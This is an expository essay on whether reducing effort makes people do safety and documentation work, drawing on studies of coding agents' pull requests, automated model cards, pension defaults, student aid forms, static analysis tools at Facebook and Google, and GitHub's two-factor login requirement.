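Many developers now use coding agents, AI programs that edit a project's files and submit the changes. An agent can update the documentation at the same time, with almost no effort from the developer. Several studies from 2026 examine whether agents do this, using a public collection of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. The agents date from December 2024 to August 2025, so they are now old, and the documentation is for software in general, not AI models specifically.

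*Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) found that 63.2% of 29,669 pull requests by agents changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for reorganisations of existing code. Many of these changes, particularly the reorganisations, may have needed no new documentation, and explanations written inside the code did not count as documentation. The study had no comparable figure for human programmers. Omissions tended to last. When an agent changed a file without documentation, a later change to that file came with documentation within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had been documented.

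Agents may make these omissions because they mostly do what developers ask, and developers ask for working code. Tedium can't be the reason on the agent's side. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, found that when agents changed both code and documentation over several steps, they started with the code 4.7 times as often as with the documentation. They also studied 557 recorded work sessions, in which 35.4% of agents' interactions with documentation involved instruction files, where developers keep standing instructions for their agents. Developers could easily add a default instruction to update the model card after every change. This could keep the card's description of the model current, but the safety results would still be out of date unless the agent also reran the tests.

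### Whether the effort is part of the point

The main objection to automatic cards is that part of the benefit of documentation comes from the effort of writing it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) raised this objection before the tools that write cards existed. It proposed a list of questions for dataset creators, much like a model card for data, and stated that the process was "not intended to be automated". Its purpose was partly to make creators reflect. They were supposed to read all the questions before collecting any data, and answering by hand would give them a chance to change their plans. If this is right, lowering c in the decision rule would also lower p, because a developer who never thinks about the questions is less likely to discover a problem.

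But people who write documentation manually don't always reflect on it. Hugging Face cards are full of stock disclaimers, and the data scientist observed by Nahar and colleagues skipped the fairness section of her template. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review, warns that full automation may discourage critical reflection, but notes that automation also saves time, helps to keep documents up to date and spares people from reconstructing details from memory. It adds that busy practitioners may get around a manual process by automating it themselves, with no accountability, and that well-designed partial automation could reduce this risk.

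Automating only some sections seems right, because the objection applies to some much more than others. Copying training settings into a form does not make an engineer more careful, and software already fills in facts such as carbon emissions reliably. But the files often contain nothing about who a model might harm until a person has thought about it, which is probably one reason language models do worst on the ethics sections.

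Supporters of automatic drafting reply that people can review the draft. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as preliminary drafts under human oversight, and Toma and colleagues think a light review focused on the error-prone sections would be enough. People may not do even that. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) looked at 119 files that a person had edited after an agent, all from documentation-related pull requests. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing. The drafts may have been good, or the people may not have read them closely. Review comments might have shown which, but the study did not examine them.

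Even a careful review does not fully replace writing the section. A reviewer can spot a false claim about safety practices because it is on the page, but a harm the draft doesn't mention is much easier to miss. Liu and colleagues raise a related worry, that heavy reliance on templates could keep developers from discussing problems the original papers had not covered. A developer who considers the ethics section pointless can also fake the review by approving the draft with a click.

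Automatic drafting would also make it harder to tell which developers have done the testing behind their documentation. Mamirov and colleagues built a program in which three language models vote on how fully a developer's public documentation covers each topic. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The program can find blank sections, but it could give a fluent paragraph written by a language model the same score as one based on weeks of testing.

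A better tool might draft the factual sections and, like DocML, ask developers about uses and harms while they can still change the model. A proper test would examine the models as well as the cards. In the DocML experiment, two participants wrote that their model had been trained using race and ethnicity. Bhat and colleagues compared the finished documents and watched recordings of the participants at work, but did not report whether writing this made either of them reconsider using the data.

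## Automatic enrolment and paperwork: experiments outside software

Economists have also tested whether people do more of something when it takes less effort, much the same idea as in the DocML experiment. Their studies covered far larger groups, with real money at stake. In two well-known cases, on American workplace pensions and applications for student aid, the effort fell while the reward stayed roughly the same. Studies of AI engineers usually lack this comparison.

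### Joining a pension by doing nothing

A 401(k) is an American pension plan in which employees save part of their pay, often with a contribution from the employer, called a match. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its enrolment rules on April 1, 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone the plan's record keeper, and choose how much to save and how to invest it. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired on or after that date unless they declined. It put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

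Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. In the earlier group, 37% participated, compared with 86% in the later one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but this seems to have mattered little. Among employees who had to enrol themselves, about 49% had joined after 15 to 27 months, whether they had faced the full waiting period or a shorter one.

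A bigger reward does not explain the jump, because both groups received the match only after a year of service and most of these employees were not yet receiving it when they decided. Madrian and Shea estimated that automatic enrolment would eventually raise participation across the company by 25 percentage points. They compared this with earlier research, which had linked a match of 50 cents on the dollar to a rise of about 10 points and financial education to a rise of 8 to 12 points. The rise linked to matching disappeared after controlling for differences between employers. These figures come from different companies and methods, but the default seems to have raised participation more than either matching or education.

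It did less for the amount that people saved. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% were contributing exactly 3%, a rate that only 11% of participants in the earlier group had chosen. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying by the participation rates gives the average over all employees, including those who saved nothing:

Before: 0.37 × 7.4% = 2.7% of pay

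After: 0.86 × 4.4% = 3.8% of pay

Participation more than doubled, but saving rose by only about one percentage point of pay. Some people probably saved less than they would have without the default. Even if every extra participant had stayed at the 3% default, that would leave another 12% of the new employees at that rate who would probably have picked a different one. Madrian and Shea's simulations suggested that people who stuck with the default might have less in total after a few years than under the old system, a warning that Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) later highlighted.

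### What was left after people changed jobs

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed the savings for longer at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the changes with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated how much would remain in the pension system after the job ended, assuming a constant investment return of 5% a year, and converted this sum into the steady savings rate that would have produced it.

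Saving rises by an average of 2.6% of income in an extrapolation from employees' first year and early estimates of how many accept the yearly increases. The rise was 0.6% after accounting for job changes, withdrawals and actual behavior. It was also 0.6% at the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment.

Part of the gap closed because employees who had to enrol themselves joined later but raised their contributions faster. Job changes also mattered a great deal. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years, often before the employer's match fully belonged to them. Those who left withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

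The yearly increases were less popular than earlier research had suggested. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Accepting required no action, so most of these employees had either refused the increase or already changed their settings. People may tolerate a default contribution of 3% of their pay but still object to later increases.

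The sample of nine firms is small, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. But the reasons for the smaller effect are believable, because other large pension data sets also show frequent job changes and withdrawals. Much of the default's benefit disappeared when employees had to make another decision.

### Help with a form compared with information about it

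American students apply for government grants and loans through the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised experiment run when the form had more than 100 questions, many of which asked for information already on the family's tax return. The participants were low-income people who had come to H&R Block, a tax preparation company, for help with their taxes.

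In one group, the tax preparer used the finished return to fill in much of the aid form, asked the remaining questions and offered to submit the form. This took about ten minutes. These families also received an estimate of the aid they could get and information about nearby colleges. A second group received the estimate, the information and encouragement to apply, but had to complete the form themselves. A comparison group received neither the help nor the personal estimate.

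Help completing the financial aid form raised the share of high school seniors who applied for aid from about 40% to 56%. The share who completed two years of college within the next three years rose from 28% to 36%. Information without help completing the form had no significant effect.

Since both treated groups received the information, the help must have made the difference. It is less clear which part of the help did so, because the preparer shortened the form, sat beside the family, answered questions and finished the job on the spot instead of leaving it for later. The families also had a strong reason to apply, because aid could be worth thousands of dollars. In the decision rule, pL + r was already large and c was the obstacle, which is when reducing friction should work best.

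In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burden of dealing with a government programme into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out that the programme exists, whether one qualifies and what to do. Compliance costs are the time and money spent on forms, documents and appointments. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of being under suspicion or losing control.

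Information mainly lowers learning costs. Help with the form lowers compliance costs and probably some of the stress. The group that received only information did not apply more often, which suggests that learning was not the main obstacle for the families.

The same division applies to safety documentation. An engineer has to find out what a section on risks should contain, do the testing and writing, and perhaps put up with colleagues who see the work as a threat to the launch. Hugging Face's template and instructions mostly lower learning costs, and programs that draft cards lower compliance costs. Neither does much for an engineer who fears looking obstructive. The data scientists who ignored their templates in the study by Nahar and colleagues resemble the families who received only information, except that the families were probably motivated.

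### Why people keep a default

Psychologists distinguish three ways a default can influence a choice. People may keep the default because changing it takes effort (ease), because they take it as advice from whoever set it (endorsement), or because they treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss (endowment).

A default can work because it is easy to accept or because people take it as good advice, but only the first involves friction. If opting out took no effort, a default that relied on ease would stop working, while one that people took as advice could still have a large effect. Madrian and Shea thought that both inertia and implied advice affected employees at the company they studied, so their results do not measure the effect of effort alone. If a safety test runs by default, engineers might likewise conclude that their employer takes it seriously,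 which would raise r or p in the decision rule without changing c.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, tried to separate the routes in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They trained two people to rate how strongly each experiment's design relied on each route. Defaults had larger effects when the design implied a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. How strongly the design relied on ease made no detectable difference.

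This is weak evidence against an effect of friction, as Jachimowicz and colleagues warn. Most of the experiments made opting out about equally easy, so there was too little variation to detect much of an effect. Governments and companies vary the difficulty of opting out much more. Chile, for instance, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

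*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), a broader meta-analysis, covered 184 results from attempts to change behavior by removing or adding obstacles. It sorted the attempts into six types, and those that changed the effort required had the largest average effect.

### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 people in total, each comparing an opt-out default with an opt-in one. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The statistic d, or Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much people differ within them:

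d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average. If the outcome follows a bell curve, a d of 0.68 means the average person in the opt-out group scores higher than about 75% of the opt-in group.

For yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a pension, the researchers used a formula based on the proportions p₁ and p₂ who said yes:

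d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By this formula, a rise from one third of people to two thirds gives a d of 0.68. The pension result, a rise from 37% to 86%, gives a d of about 1.07, well above the average. In the studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the opt-out default raised the share choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the wrong direction. Chance could explain very little of this variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other choices, and there was some evidence that they worked less well for environmental ones, but most of the variation remained unexplained. Someone who sets a new default can therefore expect it to work, but the size of the effect is hard to predict.

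### The dispute over publication bias

If journals prefer positive results, the average effect in published studies will be too high. This concern has led to a long argument about nudges, which include defaults, reminders, labels and other changes to how people encounter a choice. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 400 results and reported an average effect size of d = 0.43, along with moderate publication bias.

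Two replies appeared within months. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaged over several statistical models of how studies might go unpublished. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias. Both teams found average effects near zero.

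Two more analyses of the same data appeared in September 2026. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) also allowed for researchers who adjust their analysis until a result becomes significant. They estimated that null and negative results were published at 8.3% of the rate of positive, significant ones. Their corrected average was higher than those in the 2022 replies, but still not significantly different from zero.

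Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the near-zero averages of 2022. The corrections behind those averages assume that true effects follow a bell curve, and a bell curve centred near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Since 91% of the results in the data are positive, many negative results would have to have gone unpublished. But the data could look the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Replication Index then applied a method that does not assume a bell curve to the positive results alone.

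| Analysis | Average effect (d) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.43 | All results, uncorrected |
| Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | All results, corrected |
| Szaszi and colleagues | −0.01 to 0.08 | All results, three corrections |
| Cai and colleagues | 0.17 | One result per published study, corrected |
| Replication Index | 0.37 | Positive results only, corrected |

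Unlike the others, the last figure is an estimate of how much a nudge does when it works in the intended direction, and an employer can't know in advance whether it will. However, the objection to the bell curve is sound, and it also applies to Cai and colleagues, whose method relies on the same assumption.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average over such different studies is meaningless in any case. For example, the largest effect in the data, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when the staff served larger portions. As Replication Index explains, many customers finished their plates and so had the same score, which made the standard deviation very small and d very large. When the outcome is calories in the whole meal, d is about 0.80. It is also doubtful whether a larger portion is the same kind of intervention as a reminder or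 a pension default.

The corrections are less damaging for defaults. Maier and colleagues found inconclusive evidence for the group of nudges that includes defaults, with an estimate of 0.12 and an interval from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues exempted defaults from their scepticism, but they did so because of the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which used simpler checks for publication bias. Those checks suggested that the missing studies were ones with large effects, though Jachimowicz and colleagues warned that one of these checks is unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did.

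The average of 0.68 may well be too high. The pension evidence is stronger because participation rose by a very large amount and Choi and colleagues cite several other studies that also found a rise.

### From savers to engineers

Once an employee has joined a pension plan, the payroll department makes the deductions without anyone having to think about it again. A default can start a safety test every time someone changes a model, but an engineer still has to read the failures, decide which ones are real and fix the model. The pension results are therefore stronger evidence about whether people do the work at all than about whether they do it well or act on it. Security features that code platforms switch on by default are a closer parallel, since some can run in the background.

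The student aid experiment is more like writing a model card, because families had to answer questions. But their tax returns already contained many of the answers, much as a training script contains the settings that a card reports. An engineer who has to work out whom a model might harm is more like a preparer who has to investigate each family's finances from scratch, which could not have been done in ten minutes.

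The later pension research suggests another problem with defaults, which usually belong to a particular workplace or tool. An engineer who starts a new project, or adapts a model with different software, may leave the default tests behind just as employees left their pension plans. The falling acceptance of yearly increases also suggests caution about starting with a few tests and automatically adding more. This is only an analogy, since giving up income is different from waiting for a test to finish.

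Whether engineers want the result is probably more important. Pension savers and students benefit personally, whereas safety tests mostly protect other people. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that a nudge's influence depends on whether the person already wanted the option. A default test should therefore work well for engineers who mean to test but never get round to it. Those who expect trouble from a bad result have a reason to turn the test off, and unlike most pension savers, they have the technical skill to do so quickly.

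However, Jachimowicz and colleagues checked whether defaults had smaller effects when the choice mainly benefited others, and found no clear difference. Engineers may also treat a default from their own employer as an instruction, which would make endorsement stronger at work than in a shop. This depends on trust, because people are less likely to follow a default when they doubt the motives of whoever set it. Engineers who think the safety team doesn't understand their product might ignore its defaults.

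Defaults may work better under time pressure. In four experiments on small charitable donations, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that defaults had a clear effect when people decided quickly, but little or none when they had longer. They also describe a study in which 52% of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it was not. An engineer rushing towards a launch may leave a test on because there is no time to think about it, but might question whether it is needed if given a month to plan. However, the experiments involved donations as small as ten cents, and some gave people two seconds to decide. The pension default worked even though employees had months to change it, so defaults can still work when people have time to deliberate.

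All this assumes that somebody in the company chooses a good default. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that people who set defaults often misjudge their effects. They cite Zlatev and colleagues (2017), who found across 11 studies with more than 2,800 participants that people trying to steer someone else's choice often did no better than chance at picking the default that would do so.

Confusing instructions caused at least part of this failure. In one later experiment, 39% of students picked the right default when a task had its original wording, and 62% did when the wording was simpler. When the task was to text a friend about where to have lunch, 88% proposed the restaurant they themselves preferred. People seem to understand defaults well enough in familiar situations, but most managers are not used to choosing which safety tests should run on every model.

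Even a default that gets people to act can be set at the wrong level. The company that Madrian and Shea studied matched half of what employees saved, up to 6% of their pay, once they had worked there for a year. Its default savings rate was 3%, so employees who never changed it would receive only half of the available match. A company that makes one quick test the default for all its models could have a similar problem if teams that would have chosen a more demanding test run only the quick one.

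## Bug-finding tools at Facebook and Google

Facebook and Google have measured how often their engineers act on automated reports of ordinary software bugs. Both companies also changed how they delivered the reports, which gives some idea of how much delivery matters.

Facebook's and Google's tools use static analysis, in which software looks for faults in code without running it. In a typical fault, code assumes that a function always returns something, but the function occasionally returns nothing and the app crashes. A human reader can easily miss this if the function and the code that calls it are in different files. Static analysis also produces false positives, which are warnings about faults that can't occur.

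Both companies also use code review. Before a programmer's change joins the shared code, colleagues read it, comment on particular lines and ask for corrections.

### Infer at Facebook

Infer is a static analysis tool that Facebook acquired in 2013 along with Monoidics, the startup that made it. At first it ran once a night on all of the Facebook Android app's code and listed suspected faults. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of these issues, even though the team had worked hard to reduce false positives and believed they made up less than 20% of the warnings.

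The team then set Infer to check each change when a programmer submitted it for review and to post warnings as comments on the relevant lines. The share of reported problems that engineers fixed (the fix rate) rose above 70%. O'Hearn (2023), in *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, dates this "stark lesson" to 2014 and stresses that the analysis was the same both times.

The result surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two reasons for it. Both are forms of friction other than the time a repair takes. The first was the effort of switching attention. A developer who receives a report about other code has to put the current problem aside, remember how the other code works, and later return to the first problem. During review, the developer is already thinking about the change and expects comments on it. The second reason was relevance. It can be hard to tell who should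 fix an old fault, and the person who caused it may have left the company, whereas a comment on a new change usually reaches somebody who knows the code.

Infer could comment in time for code review only because it did not re-analyse the whole app after each change. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2015) reports that a full check of the Android and iPhone apps could take more than four hours. Infer therefore computes and stores a short summary of each function overnight, covering what the function needs to run safely and what will be true afterwards. When a change arrives, it analyses only the changed functions and those that depend on them. The team aimed for an average of ten minutes per change in 2015, and later for 15 to 20 minutes. A tool that took an hour or more might comment too late to be useful in the review. Removing this friction took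 advanced research on program analysis as well as a decision about where to show the results.

The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few issues. If the true fix rate had been 70%, the probability of developers fixing two or fewer of 20 reports would have been about one in 26 million.

The bigger problem is that the move changed which faults developers saw, as well as when they saw them. The nightly list covered faults already in the app, whereas the review comments normally covered only faults that the new change would introduce. A fault in code that has been running for months may have survived because it rarely matters, and editing working code can cause new problems. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports signs of this from a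 survey of Google's developers. They considered 74% of problems real when the compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, flagged them straight away, but only 21% when the problems were in code already in the shared codebase, probably because testing and review had caught most of the serious ones by then.

In the decision rule, moving Infer into code review lowered c, the effort. It probably also raised pL, because the faults were new, and r, because reviewers could see whether the author had responded. Friction probably still explains much of the increase, because the developers described it themselves, but the comparison can't show how much.

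The fix rate also depended on the kind of fault. Infer later gained a check for errors that occur when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time. The check's warnings also appeared in code review, and developers said they appreciated them because such errors are hard to track down. But the fix rate was only about 50%.

Lists of warnings kept outside code review can work when dealing with them is somebody's job. Facebook's tool Zoncolan looks for security and privacy faults. It posts its most reliable warnings on the code change and sends less certain ones to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change. The rest go on a list for security specialists, who aren't interrupted by it because reading it is their job. In one six-month period, Zoncolan caught 211 severe problems before the changes went in and another 122 through the list.

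### Three failed attempts with FindBugs

Google had more trouble with FindBugs, a free tool that searches Java programs for patterns that often cause bugs. In 2006, Google began to run it nightly over the whole codebase and show the results on a dashboard, but few engineers looked at them. Sadowski and colleagues explain that the dashboard was outside the engineers' usual workflow, and that engineers found it distracting to separate new warnings from old ones.

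A small team then sorted through the warnings by hand and filed the most important ones as bug reports. This worked much better than Facebook's nightly list. In 2009, a Google engineer reported that the team had run such a service for six months and filed over 1,000 bugs, of which developers fixed over 700. That is about the same fix rate as Infer's in code review. The team also ranked warnings partly by how likely developers were to fix them, which would help explain the high rate. Developers can therefore end up fixing many bugs reported outside code review if somebody selects the reports well. But selecting them took a lot of work, and Sadowski and colleagues concluded that sorting warnings by hand was not sustainable at scale.

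In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers took part in a company-wide "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and fixed 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. But according to Pugh (2012), who led the development of FindBugs, the engineers judged in more than 81% of their reviews that somebody must or should fix the problem. Pugh also counted more than 1,500 issues removed within several days, so the figure of 640 may be too low.

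Friction alone explains the Fixit result poorly, because the company had organised a week for the purpose and the engineers were already looking at the warnings. Pugh gives a better explanation, which is that the thousands of genuine coding mistakes FindBugs had found at Google were not causing problems in the running software. In the decision rule, p was high but L was small, so an engineer could agree that a fault deserved fixing and still have more valuable things to do.

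The third attempt put FindBugs in code review, where its warnings appeared automatically as comments. The same placement later worked well for Infer, but it evidently isn't enough if the warnings are poor. Google dropped FindBugs from code review in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. By then, engineers had lost confidence because too many of the warnings were useless to them. They could also each choose which warnings to see, so colleagues working on the same code saw different results. Some results arrived late or were out of date.

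Developers at Google could still run FindBugs from the command line. Thirty-five did so in 2014, 20 of them only once.

### How Tricorder kept engineers' trust

Google's next system, Tricorder, also posts warnings in code review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a platform on which teams across the company can run their own checks. When a programmer submits a change, Tricorder runs the relevant checks and adds their findings as comments. By default, most of these comments are on lines that the change touches. Most checks finish within five to ten minutes, while the average review of a change longer than one line takes over an hour.

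A new check's warnings must be easy to understand and have a clear fix, and at least 90% of them must point to what developers consider a real issue. They must also concern something that matters and be neither too rare nor too frequent. Google counts any warning that a developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive", even if the warning is technically correct. This makes the people who write the checks responsible for producing warnings that developers will act on. Developers complained roughly once a week that one check was wrong. It was right every time, but its message was unclear, and the complaints stopped after the team reworded it.

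Each comment has a "Not useful" button. Reviewers can also click "Please fix" to ask the author for a repair, and if the check has suggested one, the author can click "Apply fix". Tricorder's team uses these clicks to calculate a not-useful rate for each check:

not-useful rate = N / (N + P + A)

N, P and A are the numbers of clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix". In the 2015 account, the team put a check on probation if its rate reached 10%, and its author then had to show progress. The team might switch off a check immediately if its rate went above 25%. By 2018, the team was disabling checks above 10% until their authors improved them. Sadowski chose the 10% limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it turned out to suit developers and matched the limit at other companies.

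In January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Engineers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day, "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and "Apply fix" about 3,000 times, so "Not useful" made up roughly 3% of clicks (250/8,250). This shows that the checks rarely annoyed engineers enough to make them complain. It is a weaker measure of how often they ignored warnings, since someone who ignores one may not click anything.

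Google's management typically did not require engineers to use static analysis. But Tricorder showed its warnings in code review, where reviewers usually withheld approval until the author had dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones. Google's book chapter on static analysis mentions peer pressure from reviewers as a benefit of showing warnings there. Tricorder therefore relied on this pressure as well as on convenience.

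The chapter also reports that when Google stopped letting individual engineers hide warnings in code review, complaints came in immediately. The team discovered that one set of checks had been running on the wrong programming language. It disabled another set, for web pages, because those checks were so rarely helpful. Engineers had been quietly hiding the bad results, so nobody had repaired the checks. An easy way to opt out makes a default more tolerable, but it can also hide that the default is bad.

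For the most reliable checks, Google went further and had the compiler reject code that failed them. It had found that developers ignored compiler warnings, which didn't stop their code from compiling. Before turning a warning into an error, the team that ran the tool fixed every existing instance of the problem in the codebase, so that no project would suddenly stop working. This also spared other developers most of the work that the stricter rule would have created. Of the developers asked to approve these fixes, 57% were happy to receive them and only 2% responded negatively.

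### Why developers avoid these tools

In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 16 professional developers at a large company and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but they had many complaints about using them.

| Subject of complaint | Developers (of 20) |
|---|---|
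| Understanding the results | 19 |
| Adjusting the tool to their needs | 17 |
| Fit with their way of working | 15 |
| Presentation of the output, including false positives | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 9 |

One developer said of such tools that "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it". Another thought that unmotivated people would certainly not look at the results if they had to open a separate window to see them. This fits the decision rule, in which a small amount of friction matters most to people who gain little from the work.

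The most common complaint was partly about missing knowledge. Developers often couldn't tell from a warning what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead, and better placement would not solve that. The sample was also small and included only people who had used the tools, so it cannot represent developers who had never heard of the tools or saw no point in trying them.

More recent research puts more emphasis on false positives. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on tools that look for security faults. More than two thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. Lengthy setup, the manual work of fixing problems and disruption followed. Because these are counts of papers, they show what researchers write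 about more than what takes developers the most time. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a survey published in 2026, describes a study of 30 Java projects in which developers were more likely to fix warnings that gave them enough context to understand and repair the fault.

Some evidence suggests that the tools are worth the trouble despite their low use. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) used detailed work logs from 35 projects in three organisations to estimate what would have happened without static analysis. The tools reduced both remaining faults and total effort, because fixing a fault early took less time than fixing it during testing. The comparison relies on a model, and teams that keep such careful logs are probably more disciplined than most. Still, it suggests that developers who avoid these tools may be losing time overall.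 Engineers may overlook the savings because they come later, while the interruption is immediate.

Engineers' trust in a tool matters less when they have to use it. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* examined a tool at the Chinese company Tencent that scans every change before it can join the codebase. In the study's data, published in January 2026, 328 of 433 warnings (76%) were false, and the share was above 90% with the cases the researchers had discarded. Tencent's engineers still took the warnings seriously, as part of the company's review process. A Google team would have disabled a check like this. Tencent accepted the false alarms, and the time its engineers spent on them, because it did not want to miss real bugs.

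Experience at Facebook and Google suggests that where warnings appeared and whether engineers trusted them mattered more than asking engineers to run a tool. Voluntary commands and dashboards attracted few users, and Google's special week left most of the reviewed warnings unfixed. The systems that lasted ran automatically, appeared during work engineers were already doing, and kept false alarms low. However, both companies also showed the warnings to reviewers, which gave engineers a social reason to respond. Automated alerts about insecure software components often lack this advantage, since they can arrive when nobody is reviewing the code.

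### From bug reports to safety evaluations

A bug report is much easier to act on than the result of a safety evaluation. It points to a line of code, and the repair may take a few minutes or a single click. A safety evaluation might show that a model gives dangerous advice in 4% of test conversations. The developer then has to work out whether 4% is too much, what caused it, and whether to retrain the model, add a filter or delay the launch. Retraining could also make the model worse at something else. Showing developers such a result at a more convenient time does little to reduce the work of responding to it.

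Many safety evaluations would not have qualified for Tricorder, because its rules excluded checks that give a score without an obvious remedy, such as measures of code complexity or predictions of where bugs are likely. Sadowski and colleagues had good reason to exclude these checks, since engineers would have learned to ignore Tricorder's comments. But an AI developer can't drop a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons just because the result is hard to act on.

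The two reasons that Facebook's developers gave also apply only in part. Running quick safety tests automatically on each change would reproduce part of Infer's success, because an engineer who edits a chatbot's instructions could get the results while the change is still fresh in mind. But tests with human participants can't finish within 20 minutes. Relevance is a problem too, because a harmful behavior may come from training data that several teams assembled months earlier. In that case, no single change caused the behavior, so it isn't obvious who should receive the comment.

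The feedback button is even harder to transfer. At Google, the repairs were small, so engineers mostly clicked "Not useful" when a warning was wrong, trivial or unclear. If a warning could delay a launch, they would also have a reason to click the button when the warning was right. A rule that removes any test above a 10% complaint rate might then remove the most important tests first. A safety team could still use the complaints to repair confusing or broken tests, but people with no stake in the launch date should decide which tests to keep.

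Such a button would also catch only false alarms, because nobody complains about a reassuring result. METR's tests of o1 may have been falsely reassuring, since many of the model's failures were probably spurious. To find faults that Zoncolan missed, Facebook used security reviews and reports from outsiders whom it paid to look for vulnerabilities. It had recorded about 11 missed faults by 2019. An AI developer would likewise need outside testers or records of real incidents to find out what its automatic tests had missed.

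Zoncolan is probably a better precedent for safety evaluations than Infer. Facebook tolerated more false positives for security faults than for ordinary ones because missing a security fault could do more harm, and it had specialists to handle uncertain cases. An AI developer could similarly send clear, easily repaired failures to the engineer who made the change, and ambiguous results to a safety specialist. At Facebook, the security engineer on duty could block a single change, which might delay its author by a day. Blocking a model's release could harm the company far more, so the specialist would need much stronger backing from management.

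## Security features on code platforms: optional, default and required

Facebook and Google could decide which tools their own engineers used. GitHub doesn't employ the millions of programmers whose code it hosts, but it has still changed their security habits on a large scale. It required two-factor login, blocked password uploads by default, and left automatic updates of outside components largely optional. These features differ in much more than how GitHub introduced them, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than an experiment would.

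### Required: two-factor login

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Programmers' accounts are attractive targets because an attacker who controls one can add malicious code to software that many other people install.

Few people used 2FA while it was voluntary. Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022) gives GitHub's figures for May 2022, when 16.5% of active GitHub users had it, compared with 6.44% on npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages (reusable pieces of software). Many accounts probably held nothing that anybody else relied on, so going without 2FA was not necessarily careless.

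In February 2022, GitHub began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) from the maintainers of the top 100 npm packages, where a break-in would do the most damage. It then announced that everyone who contributes code on GitHub would need 2FA by the end of 2023, and began with small groups in March 2023. McKay (2023) reported for the news site IT Brew that users had 45 days to set up 2FA once GitHub had selected them. After that, GitHub prompted those who hadn't set it up whenever they tried to log in.

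According to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024), nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 turned on two-factor authentication (2FA). Among all active contributors, including those not yet selected and people who only comment on others' projects, adoption rose by 54%. If this is a relative increase from about the 2022 level, the share would have reached only about 25%. GitHub also lists PyPI, the main Python package registry, among the platforms that joined the effort.

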